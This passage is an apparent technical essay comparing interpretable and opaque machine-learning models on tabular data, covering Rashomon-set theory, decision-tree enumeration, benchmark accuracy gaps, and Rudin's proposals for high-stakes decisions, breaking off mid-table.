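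Rudin and colleagues also say that imitating an already chosen model with a simpler one will probably involve a trade-off between simplicity and fit. This is hard to reconcile with the closeness assumption, under which every good complex model has a simple one that closely imitates it. Both can be true only if $\delta$ is fairly large or the simpler class isn't very simple.

A simple model can also be as accurate as a complex one without being close to it, because the two can make errors about different people. Two linear models with nearly equal accuracy did so on the COMPAS data. A data set may therefore have an accurate simple model even if the closeness assumption is false.

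Another defense of Rudin's second premise is that, with so many good models, some must be simple by chance. Semenova, Rudin and Parr calculate the probability for a class of simple models drawn at random from the class of complex ones, an example they call artificial. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random sample of 526 will almost certainly include a good one.

On real data, good models are far rarer than that. Even on the data sets where Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the share of good models large, at most about one in $10^{39}$ trees of depth seven had an error within five points of the best. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of depth-four trees on 20 features at about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$. If these were a random sample of the depth-seven trees, the chance that even one was good would be about 1 in $10^{20}$. Small trees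 are often accurate, so they must be much better than random members of the larger class, and the number of good models can't explain why.

### From noisy outcomes to simpler models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose an explanation that starts from noise in the outcomes. Their route from noise to simpler models has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable, so its error on a sample is a less reliable guide to its error on new cases.
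2. A flexible model then fits chance patterns in the training data and does worse on new cases.
3. The developer notices this in validation and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are good, so the developer may find an even simpler one that is about as accurate.

Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and someone reverses 20% of the labels at random. The model's error rises to $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 26\%$. The standard deviation of its measured error on 1,000 cases rises from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

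Noise also makes models look closer in accuracy. If a simpler model was wrong about 15% of cases before the noise, it is now wrong about 29%, and its gap with the more complex model has shrunk from five percentage points to three. A developer who tolerates a three-point difference would now count the two as equally good, although the simpler model has not improved.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues tested the steps in their argument by adding noise to real data. As they flipped more labels in four data sets, validation favoured shallower trees. On 12 data sets, flipping up to a quarter of the labels increased the average number of depth-four trees in the Rashomon set. Across 19 data sets, the share of good models fell as the class became more complex. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets is supported more by experiments than by proofs.

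The fourth step adds less than it seems to, because it measures the share of models in a class that are close to the best one *in the same class*. If a class has only one model, that share is 100%, however bad the model is. The third step provides the evidence that the simpler class is accurate, because there the developer compares it with the complex class on data not used for training. After that step, the developer has a simpler model that does at least as well, so they don't need an argument that one exists.

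Rudin describes a project she began working on in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' notes and records of electrical equipment going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

The third step also depends on how much data the developer has. Suppose a problem has ten yes/no features, and all 1,024 combinations are equally common. The outcome is positive 70% of the time if an odd number of features are present and 30% of the time if an even number are. The best possible predictor is right 70% of the time. A tree of depth nine or less is right only half the time, because each of its leaves covers as many odd combinations as even ones. With 500 training cases, small and large trees all do badly, and a developer who tries both might settle for a small one. With a million cases, there are about 1,000 for each combination,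 and a tree with 1,024 leaves beats every small tree by 20 percentage points. The noise is the same in both situations, so noise alone doesn't guarantee an accurate small tree, although real outcomes rarely depend on whether the number of features present is odd or even.

### Similar scores from very different algorithms

As a rule of thumb, Semenova, Rudin and Parr also suggest searching for a simple model when very different algorithms get similar scores on a data set, because its Rashomon set may be large.

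They tested this on 38 public data sets with five algorithms: logistic regression, CART (Breiman's method for building a decision tree), random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. To estimate the share of good models, they sampled 250,000 trees of depth seven for each split of the data and counted those with an error within five points of the lowest that any algorithm achieved. Where the share was relatively large, the five algorithms scored within about five points of one another.

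The rule of thumb depends on the reverse, that similar scores imply a large set, and this did not always hold. On some data sets the algorithms did equally well although the estimated share of good models was small. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest that this may partly be a fault of the measure, because irrelevant features add many bad models to the class, which reduces the share of good ones. The algorithms might also score alike because they have all found nearly the same model, which a developer can check by comparing their predictions.

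The rule is less useful if the algorithms include simple ones, such as logistic regression and CART, the two simplest of the five. If these match the others, the developer already has a fairly simple model and can test it directly. The rule matters more when only complex algorithms have been tried, but similar scores are then weaker evidence that an accurate simple model exists, because all of those algorithms may be using a pattern that no simple model can represent. A gap of five points is also large for a deployer.

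### Problems with little noise

Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, mostly ones with data in tables. Recognising objects in photographs is not noisy, because the correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair". A developer with enough examples can therefore keep improving a complex model without fitting it to random outcomes. The closeness assumption is also implausible for photographs, because nobody knows a short formula that turns the brightness of thousands of pixels into the word "chair". According to Rudin, neural networks dominate image recognition and language processing, which she considers noiseless, but have made little difference on many noisy problems.

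Rudin and colleagues add that a Rashomon set can be extremely small if a complicated function determines the labels without noise. Imitating an opaque model is such a case, because the labels are the model's own outputs and the same input always gets the same label. A simple model may therefore fit the real outcomes as well as the opaque model does and still be a poor copy of it. This is a problem for Haghighat and colleagues' suggestion that a deployer could train one interpretable model to imitate reconciled predictions. Training the interpretable model on the outcomes themselves may be better.

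Some problems without noise are still easy for simple models. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because different digits are far apart in the data. Whether a problem is noisy also depends on the features. A person's age and weight leave much uncertainty about whether she has a tumour, but a good scan may leave very little.

### Simple classes and understandable models

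In the theorem, a simpler class is one that is smaller or less flexible, not necessarily one whose models a person can follow. A class of ten huge neural networks would count as simple in one version of the argument, because it has only ten members. The argument that noise leads to simpler models has the same problem. When Semenova, Chen and colleagues added noise, the boosted ensembles chosen by validation also had fewer trees, but cutting an ensemble from 500 trees to 100 doesn't make it possible to follow. Even a single tree of depth seven can have 128 leaves.

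Applying the theorem to interpretable models requires choosing a simpler class that contains only models people can follow, such as trees with at most seven leaves. The closeness assumption has to hold for that class, and it becomes less plausible as the class gets smaller.

The features have to be understandable as well. The FICO data include an external risk estimate, which is itself a risk score. A loan officer could follow a short tree that used it without knowing how the score was calculated. Conversely, some rules are easy to follow but don't belong to the chosen class. A person can apply the rule in the ten-feature example by adding up the features and checking whether the total is odd, but no small tree can express it.

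Breiman and Rudin disagree partly about what counts as simple. Rudin thinks Breiman meant only linear models and the trees that CART produces. She also includes additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and trees that a computer has optimised as a whole. In a linear model, the score has to change with age at a constant rate. In an additive model, the predicted risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, and people can still read the curve. Breiman's view may hold for the simple models he knew but not for simple models in general.

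### Listing every good small tree

A deployer can use an accurate simple model only if it can find one. CART adds one split at a time and never revises an earlier one. In the 100-case example from Marx and colleagues, the label is positive if exactly one of two features is present, so splitting on either feature alone leaves both halves evenly divided between positive and negative cases. The first split has no immediate benefit, and a method that selects splits on that basis has no basis for choosing it, even though a two-level tree classifies every case correctly. Rudin argues that Breiman mistook the failures of CART for failures of decision trees in general.

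Finding the best small tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem, but modern programs are fast enough for many practical ones. On the FICO data, one program took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree with a test accuracy of about 72%, close to that of boosted trees.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, went further and listed every good small tree for real data sets. Their program, TreeFARMS, gives each tree a score equal to its training error plus a penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by a percentage point to be worth adding. The program then works as follows:

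1. It finds the tree with the lowest score and sets a limit, for example 5% above that score.
2. It builds other trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it adds up the errors in the finished leaves, the penalty for the leaves so far and the fewest errors that the unfinished parts could make.
3. If the total is above the limit, it discards the unfinished tree along with every tree that could grow from it.
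4. It stores the trees that remain, keeping only one copy of the branches they share.

The unfinished parts of a tree often can't classify every case correctly, because people with identical features always get the same prediction. If their outcomes differ, at least the minority will be misclassified. Suppose the best tree has an error of 28% and five leaves, which gives a score of $0.28 + 0.05 = 0.33$ and a limit of 0.3465. Suppose also that an unfinished tree has six leaves, its finished leaves misclassify 20% of all cases, and conflicting outcomes make errors on another 9% unavoidable. Its score can't be lower than $0.20 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.35$, so the program can discard it and every tree that would grow from it.

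On the COMPAS data, with a penalty of 0.005 and a limit 15% above the best score, the list contained about $10^{12}$ trees. The program can draw random trees from a list that is too long to store. If the list is short enough to store, a deployer can pick the tree with the smallest gap between groups, or one that never lowers the predicted risk for an extra missed payment.

The time and memory needed for an exact list grow exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of features. A program by Heile and colleagues avoids most of this work. Before exploring a split, it quickly builds a good tree below it and drops the split if that tree's score is over the limit. The program is orders of magnitude faster than exact methods and regularly finds almost every tree on the full list, but it can't generally guarantee that its list is complete. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*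 (2025) describes a method that lists the best trees first and can stop at a chosen number. TreeFARMS and the program by Heile and colleagues need yes/no features, so a developer has to convert numbers such as income beforehand. *ArborEnum* (2026) extends the approach to continuous features, with exact and approximate versions.

### Whether a simple model may, probably does or does exist

If a lender's data are noisy and different algorithms score similarly on them, an accurate simple model *may* exist, which is reason enough to look for one. To say that one *probably* exists, the lender needs to know how often such searches have succeeded on similar data. Rudin says they succeed on most noisy problems with tabular data. Experiments by Semenova, Rudin and Parr support this to some extent, but most of their 38 data sets had only 15–25 features, so a lender with thousands of features has less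 reason for confidence.

Rudin and colleagues make the stronger claim that someone who knows only that a problem is noisy can determine, before seeing any data, whether accurate simple models will exist. They suggest that policymakers could rely on this when deciding whether to require interpretable models. The ten-feature example shows that the claim is not always true if "simple" means a small tree, and the experiments with added noise show only a tendency.

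To show that such a model exists, the lender has to build one and test it on fresh data. Rudin and colleagues recommend training complex models first to see what accuracy is possible, then trying to match it with modern interpretable methods. If the lender finds a scorecard that matches that accuracy, it doesn't matter whether the theorem's assumptions hold.

A failed search is harder to interpret. If an exact program finds that the best tree with at most seven leaves has a training error of 31%, no tree of that size does better on those data. If boosted trees have an error of 25% on new applicants, the lender can be fairly confident that no seven-leaf tree using the same features will match them. A larger tree or an additive model still might.

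## What interpretable models cost in accuracy

A lender can learn how often an interpretable model matches the best opaque one only from experiments that test both kinds on the same data, not from the theorem about simple models. On tabular data, the results range from no measurable loss of accuracy to a very large one. The typical loss has grown since 2025 because the best opaque models have improved.

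### What a fair comparison needs

A researcher comparing the accuracy of an interpretable model with that of a less interpretable one should tune both, trying many settings and keeping those that do best on validation data. Both models should use the same features, and the researcher should report the difference in accuracy with an uncertainty interval. The researcher should also say what counts as interpretable, since a decision tree with seven leaves is much easier to follow than one with 7,000.

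*TabArena* (2025) meets most of these conditions. It introduced a benchmark of 51 tabular data sets that rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess. If one method's rating is $d$ points above another's, the share of comparisons it should win is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

In many tests, the most accurate interpretable method is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that usually also includes a few terms for pairs of features. On the benchmark, a tuned EBM was rated 1236 and tuned LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, was rated 1450, each with a margin of about 25 points. At those ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM about 77% of the time.

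Tuning can matter as much as the type of model. In the newer ranking in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), LightGBM's rating rose from 1203 with default settings to 1427 after tuning. That gain is slightly larger than the gap between the tuned EBM and tuned LightGBM, so a researcher who tuned only the EBM would probably have reported a tie.

Elo ratings show how often a method wins but not by how much. *TabArena* also reports how far a method's error would fall, on average, if the user could switch to the best method for each data set. It would fall by 15% for the tuned EBM and 9% for tuned LightGBM, which implies that the EBM's errors are roughly 7% larger than LightGBM's.

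### Sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets

The largest recent study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compares interpretable methods only with one another. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on 137 regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number such as a price, and seven on 79 yes/no classification tasks. Four methods were in both groups, so they tested twelve in all. They tuned every method on every data set and limited ordinary decision trees to six levels.

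For regression, EBMs ranked first, followed by a group of three methods: symbolic regression (a search for a short formula), additive models built from small neural networks, and polynomial regression. Plain linear models and decision trees did worse. For classification, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the tests could not establish a clear order among the rest. A lender choosing an interpretable classifier therefore has a reason to try an EBM first, but little reason to expect any particular method to come second.

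Billa and colleagues also compared ordinary decision trees with trees optimised as a whole. The optimised trees were much smaller, and so easier to read, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. Better optimisation therefore did not improve accuracy here, although Rudin blames CART for trees' reputation for inaccuracy.

To test the models on shifted data, the team changed the share of positive cases by up to a factor of two for classification. For regression, they trained each model without one quarter of the range of outcomes and tested it on that quarter, such as the most expensive houses. The three best regression methods remained the best, while polynomial regression and decision trees fell in the ranking. The classification results again overlapped. These tests change the mix of outcomes, so they provide little evidence about other changes, such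 as a hospital's new camera. The ranking could also have stayed stable even if every method became less accurate.

### An opaque model against an additive one

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) directly compares the AUC of opaque and interpretable models. In lending, AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

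The opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917 (95% interval 0.913 to 0.921), and an additive model made of smooth curves had 0.900 (0.896 to 0.904). Out of 1,000 pairs of applicants with different outcomes, the opaque models would rank about 83 in the wrong order and the additive model 100. AUC does not take into account where the lender sets its cut-off, so this difference does not mean 17 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) notes that TabArena also uses AUC for yes/no tasks, so the EBM's larger errors there are also partly ranking errors.

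Selbæk and Hammer then tested how much of an opaque model's accuracy its post-hoc explanations retain. They averaged the scores from SHAP, a common feature-attribution method, into a curve for each feature, then predicted new cases by adding up the curves' values. They did the same with LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, and with partial dependence, which averages the opaque model's predictions at each value of a feature.

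| Predictor | AUC | Share of the opaque models' advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four types) | 0.917 | 100% |
| Additive model | 0.900 | 96% |
| Curves from SHAP | 0.895 | 95% |
| Curves from partial dependence | 0.890 | 94% |
| Linear model | 0.883 | 92% |
| Curves from LIME | 0.845 | 83% |

They conclude that a deployer who uses an opaque model with explanations keeps its accuracy and loses little of what the additive model would have shown. But a plain linear model also reaches 92%, so recovering most of the advantage is not a demanding test. On the harder test of reproducing the opaque model's own predictions, the SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation. The rest includes interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. An additive model's curves are its whole calculation, but if an interaction in the opaque model decided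 an applicant's case, she could get the wrong reason from the SHAP curves.

The AUC comparison uses only eight data sets, because the other five in the study had numerical outcomes. The intervals reflect different random splits of those data, and Selbæk and Hammer say results vary much more between data sets. They tuned the opaque models but don't describe tuning the additive one, which may exaggerate the gap. But the best of the four opaque types may have done better than their average. Selbæk and Hammer also left out a standard German credit data set because most of its columns have only two values.

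### Tabular foundation models

Until recently, the opaque models to beat on tabular data were boosted trees, which a developer trains separately for each task. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developer trains once, on a great many tables, and that can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, describe one from Google with about 400 million adjustable numbers. It works as follows:

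1. Google's team generates artificial tables from random networks of cause and effect, and trains the model to predict hidden labels in them.
2. A lender gives the trained model a table of past applicants with known outcomes, together with a new applicant's file.
3. The model compares values within each column and within each row, and condenses each row into a list of 1,024 numbers.
4. It compares the new applicant's list with those of the past applicants, through 24 layers of calculation, and outputs a prediction.

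Nobody can follow TabFM's calculation by hand, and each prediction depends on the whole table of past applicants. On TabArena's classification tasks, TabFM's typical error was about 18% lower than that of a neural network tuned separately for each data set. *Thinking in Depth* rates TabFM at 1883, with a margin of roughly 100 points, so it should beat tuned LightGBM about 93% of the time. A tuned linear model is rated only 997.

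*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports plain accuracy for another foundation model, TabICLv2, on four collections of classification data sets. CatBoost is a boosted-tree program, and TICL³ is the paper's own model, designed as an interpretable alternative.

| Collection | Data sets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression | TICL³ |
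|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 85.6% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% | 83.3% |

If every data set counts equally, the EBM is 1.1 percentage points behind CatBoost and 3.5 points behind TabICLv2. On this evidence, choosing an EBM loses about three times as much accuracy as it did before foundation models.

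That estimate may not apply to a large lender. Eisenberg and colleagues limited each training set to 1,600 rows, and a model that has already learned from other tables probably has its greatest advantage when data are scarce. They also ran the rival methods with fixed settings and gave no uncertainty interval for the accuracy gap. The model's lead in testing may also shrink once it is in use. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites a benchmark in which TabPFN v2, an earlier foundation model, performed poorly when the available features changed.

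### Interpretable models built to match them

TICL³ recovers most of the lost accuracy and is 1.1 points behind TabICLv2. It first fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole data set. For each new person, it then uses the foundation model to find up to 400 similar past cases and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. Adding the two models gives a linear score for that person, with a visible weight for each feature.

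TICL³ is not interpretable if that means a person can follow its whole calculation. A person can check the final sum, but not how the foundation model chose the similar cases or produced the predictions that the weights imitate. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with zero weight may still have influenced the result, and that a small change in someone's file can substantially change the explanation. On ten data sets, the shared linear model alone was 76.1% accurate, and adding the second model for each person raised this to 89.9%. Most of the gain over a single linear rule therefore comes from the second model, which depends on the opaque selection of cases.

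In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) start with an ordinary neural network instead. They convert its internal calculations into a larger set of features, only some of which are active for any one case, and predict from a weighted sum of those features. They then look for a short rule, such as "unmarried, aged 37 or under, with limited education", to describe the cases in which each feature is most active. Their model scored about as well as the original network on all seven data sets. But a reader needs 19 rules on average to follow one credit decision, and 115 to follow one prediction of forest type. The rules are also only approximate. The one about unmarried people covers 61% of the cases it is supposed to describe.

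Other researchers use a foundation model only to help build a simple model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which estimates all the curves of an additive model in one step. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which interactions an additive model should include. Both methods produce an additive model, so a person can check its predictions without using the foundation model.

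### What people could understand

These comparisons assume that people understand the models researchers call interpretable. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this assumption on two public policy tasks: choosing which Portuguese students should get extra tutoring, and which houses near Seattle a tax assessor should inspect. In both tasks, the best opaque model beat the best interpretable one on plain accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

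The results differed when the researchers measured what each agency needed. The assessor can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the relevant measure is the share of houses at the top of the list that really are expensive. This share was 85% for the best opaque model and 78% for the best interpretable one. With 21,613 houses, the assessor would make about 5,400 inspections, and the opaque model would pick about 380 more houses correctly. For the students, the two kinds of model tied at 77%.

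Bell and colleagues then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person saw one opaque and one interpretable model, and had to predict each model's output for one case and name its most important feature. People did about as well with the opaque models as with the interpretable ones, and rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree wrongly assumed that the feature at the top was the most important.

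The results show that a tree diagram or a formula doesn't guarantee understanding. They are weaker evidence that opaque models are equally understandable. Every participant received a list of the model's most important features, which largely revealed the answer to the second task. The opaque model in the survey was a random forest, which was no better than the decision tree at choosing houses, so participants never worked with the more accurate model. They also didn't have to find a mistake in a model in either task, though finding mistakes is one of the main reasons for wanting to follow a model's calculation.

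Unfamiliar features can also make a simple model hard to understand. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets. They then took the ten most useful features and kept the five that people understood best. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they have not yet tested whether the resulting explanations help anyone.

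### A one-point gap in 100,000 decisions

Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year. Its opaque model is right 75% of the time and its scorecard 74%, so the scorecard makes 26,000 errors, 1,000 more than the opaque model. That difference is a net figure. The models might disagree on 10,000 applications, with the scorecard wrong on 5,500 of them and right on the other 4,500.

The lender first has to know that the accuracy gap is real. If the models disagree about 10% of applicants, the lender needs about 3,800 test cases before the 95% interval around a measured one-point gap excludes zero. With 1,000, the margin of error is about two points.

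An interpretable model can make up for the lost accuracy if it helps people catch mistakes. After subtracting any correct decisions they overturn, the loan officers would have to correct 1,000 more errors than with the opaque model, or about 4% of the scorecard's errors. They might manage this if the files often contain mistakes that a visible calculation reveals, such as a debt the applicant has already repaid. They probably won't if the files are correct and they have no other information.

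The kind of error matters as much as the number. Suppose a wrong approval costs the lender $10,000 and a wrong refusal costs it $1,000. The 1,000 extra errors then cost $1 million if they are all refusals and $10 million if they are all approvals. The less accurate model can even be more profitable. If the scorecard makes 2,000 more wrong refusals but 1,000 fewer wrong approvals, it is still one point less accurate but saves the lender $8 million. That figure doesn't include the harm to the 2,000 additional people it wrongly refuses.

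In medicine, a one-point gap in accuracy can easily outweigh the benefits of interpretability. If the simpler model missed 1,000 more tumours, doctors would need to catch nearly all of them by checking its reasoning. For a decision that is easy to reverse, such as which students to offer tutoring, the same gap might matter less than teachers' ability to spot a bad recommendation.

### Average gaps and particular data sets

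A lender can't tell from a benchmark average how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model. Elhadri and colleagues report macro F1 scores for two simple models and for boosted trees on each of their seven data sets. Macro F1 balances false alarms against missed cases and gives every class equal weight.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Boosted trees | Gap to the better simple model (points) |
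|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 70.1 | 64.5 | 71.6 | 1.5 |
| Bank customers leaving | 60.1 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 1.5 |
| High income (Adult data) | 78.2 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 2.8 |
| Spam email | 92.1 | 91.5 | 95.7 | 3.6 |
| Car ratings | 35.8 | 93.2 | 97.4 | 4.2 |
| Forest type | 47.6 | 84.4 | 94.2 | 9.8 |
| Hand gestures | 22.4 | 44.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |

The average gap is 6.1 points, but five of the seven data sets have a smaller gap and two have a much larger one. The credit data cover only 1,000 applicants, so their 1.5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The choice of simple model can affect accuracy more than the choice between a simple model and an opaque one. Someone who tried only logistic regression on the car data would have found a gap of 62 points instead of 4.

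In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, researchers describe their study of nearly 100 classification data sets. For almost 70% of them, a more explainable model did as well as the opaque ones. A lender still doesn't know, however, whether an explainable model would do as well on its own data.

The lender also cannot easily find this out from the general features of its data. Billa and colleagues tried to predict which interpretable method would do better from measures such as the number of cases and features and how much the classes overlap. This worked fairly well for regression but almost never for classification. The lender therefore has to compare both kinds of model on its own records.

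### Images and language

All of these comparisons use tables, in which each column already means something to a person. Individual pixels in a photograph have no such meaning, and no scorecard or short tree that works directly on them comes close to a neural network at recognising ordinary objects. Some image models compare parts of a new picture with parts of known examples, which makes the last step easy to understand, but a neural network still computes which parts are similar.

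Post-hoc explanations don't reliably fill this gap. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) warn that image changes too small for people to notice can make an explanation highlight the wrong features.

Simple models can compete on narrow language tasks if someone first turns the text into a table. The spam data consist mostly of word and character frequencies, and logistic regression comes within four points of boosted trees on them. But a scorecard can't summarise a patient's records or answer a customer's question. For open-ended tasks like these, nobody can measure how much accuracy would be lost by using an interpretable model, because no interpretable model can do them.

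## Should high-stakes decisions require interpretable models?

Even when an interpretable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, a deployer may prefer the opaque one because it is quicker to build or easier to sell. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that deployers shouldn't be allowed to choose the opaque model in such cases in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. She uses "black box" both for models too complicated to follow and for simple ones their owners keep secret.

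### Rudin's argument

Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation is sometimes wrong about the model it explains.
2. When people can't follow a model, they are less likely to notice mistakes in its data or in how they use it.
3. In high-stakes decisions, such mistakes can cost people their freedom or their health, and the company that sold the model rarely bears that cost.
4. For many of these decisions, an equally accurate interpretable model exists.
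5. A deployer therefore needs a special justification for using an opaque one.

Rudin points out that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, the deployer could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about one case in ten. Even an explanation that matches the model's predictions can give the wrong reasons for them. ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS in which race mattered, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history, so race could improve a linear approximation even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

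This step is too strong if it applies to every explanation. An explanation such as "Your debts raised your estimated risk" can be true even though it leaves out most of the calculation. Rudin suggests calling such accounts summaries of predictions, which seems fair, but some applicants may need only a true summary.

For the second step, Rudin notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, which staff have to enter correctly. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, then $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or 73%, of the forms contain at least one error. With three pieces of information, only 3% would. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account, but she suspects that many don't know this.

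These problems come from long questionnaires and secrecy as much as from complexity. According to Rudin, the documentation suggests that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. People would make as few typing errors entering data for a neural network with three inputs as for a three-line rule.

Her best example for the fourth step is such a rule. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18–20, is aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. The fourth step is less certain for other tasks, since the best opaque models for tabular data have improved a good deal since 2018.

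### Two proposed rules

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The first would ban deploying a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well, and selling the black box might count as false advertising. To replace the lost licence fees, someone could pay developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public. The second, weaker rule would require an organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

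The first rule needs a threshold for how close in accuracy two models must be to count as equal. If any measurable difference counts, a company with a large test set can justify an opaque model that is only 0.2 points better. If models within two points count as equal, the rule will sometimes forbid the more accurate one. The rule also has no effect until someone has built the interpretable model, which a defendant or a patient cannot do.

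The second rule avoids that problem by requiring the company to look for an interpretable model. But the company also decides how much effort to put into the search, and if it tunes the interpretable model badly, the opaque one will seem necessary. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to prevent this, but that would work only if outsiders could get the data and build an interpretable model more accurate than the one the company reported.

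Both rules also depend on what counts as interpretable. Rudin wants a broad definition that varies by field. It includes models with a single sensible constraint, such as a predicted risk that never falls when a certain feature rises, though she considers these far from fully transparent. It also includes image networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples. A broad definition makes the rules easier to comply with, but a judge couldn't check a defendant's score by hand with most of the models it allows. A regulator would have to decide whether it wanted easier compliance or scores that a judge can check before it could write the definition.

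### Mistakes in New York's manhole records

Rudin bases part of her case on a project to predict manhole fires in New York. Columbia University and Con Edison, the city's power company, had been working together since 2004 to predict failures from the company's old records. In *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, Rudin, Waltz and colleagues describe how bad those records were.

The team needed to know which cables entered which manholes. The cable records came from the accounting department and the manhole locations from another source, and matching them by manhole identifier worked for only about half of the cable records. The team then made the spelling consistent, allowed for clerks who had entered the code of a neighbouring block, and chose the nearest manhole when one end of a cable could belong to several. These changes raised the share matched to about three-quarters.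 When the team plotted the lengths of the matched cables, about 5% were too long to be real, so they used those cables to look for more mistakes.

Such mistakes can make a ranking useless. If a bad match links a cable to a few failures that happened elsewhere, the cable looks dangerous and moves to the top of the list, the part that matters most for repairs. The team could catch these cases by studying the top of the list one item at a time. *Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that automatically compiled a profile of any manhole from its data. Before that, studying one manhole took several days and the result was still incomplete. The profiles helped experts remove outliers and features that only seemed to predict fires.

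The manhole model added up weighted features that the engineers understood. Rudin writes that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. If that is typical, a deployer who accepts an interpretable model with slightly lower accuracy at first may end up with a more accurate one. In a 2026 keynote, Rudin said that black-box models had failed on this project because engineers couldn't troubleshoot them, and that accuracy improved after the switch to interpretable ones.

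The manhole project is good evidence that checking the data is worthwhile, but weaker evidence that the model has to be interpretable. The team found the impossible cables by plotting cable lengths. Each profile contained data about a manhole, so engineers could have used the profiles with an opaque model's ranking too. An interpretable model also lets engineers see which feature put a manhole near the top of the ranking, and so which record to check first.

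Like an interpretable model, a post-hoc explanation can sometimes reveal that a model relies on the wrong information. Rudin mentions a neural network for X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She says an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this.

### Conflicting explanations for the same decision

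An explanation can also be faithful to the model and still mislead the applicant. Suppose two equally accurate models both refuse her, one mainly because she uses most of her available credit and the other mainly because she has recently applied for several loans. Each model's explanation is true of that model, but the lender can't tell her that her credit use is *the* reason she is a bad risk, because the other model predicts default just as well while giving it little weight. Paying down her cards may not help her either, since the lender may have retrained its model by the time she applies again.

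In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. For each of five financial data sets, they trained 1,000 neural networks that differed only in random starting weights. They then used SHAP and two other methods to find the five features that mattered most to each network's prediction for a given person.

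On the FICO data, two networks shared about 75% of their top five SHAP features, counting a feature as shared only if it pushed both predictions in the same direction. An applicant would therefore usually get three or four of the same reasons from another network. All five features matched for only 18% of people.

Ley and colleagues also tested whether combining networks makes the explanations more consistent. Averaging four networks helped, and they found two cheap ways to get more out of the same four. One is to add small random changes to a network's weights and average the results. The other uses the fact that a curve of almost equally good networks often connects two trained ones. If the two have weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, the curve is

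$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\omega_1 + 2t(1-t)\theta + t^2\omega_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where training chooses $\theta$ so that the error stays low all the way along. Every value of $t$ then gives another network to average. The table shows how often two models, or two separately built ensembles, had the same top five SHAP features with the same directions.

| Data set | Single networks | Ensembles of four | Ensembles of four, with both additions |
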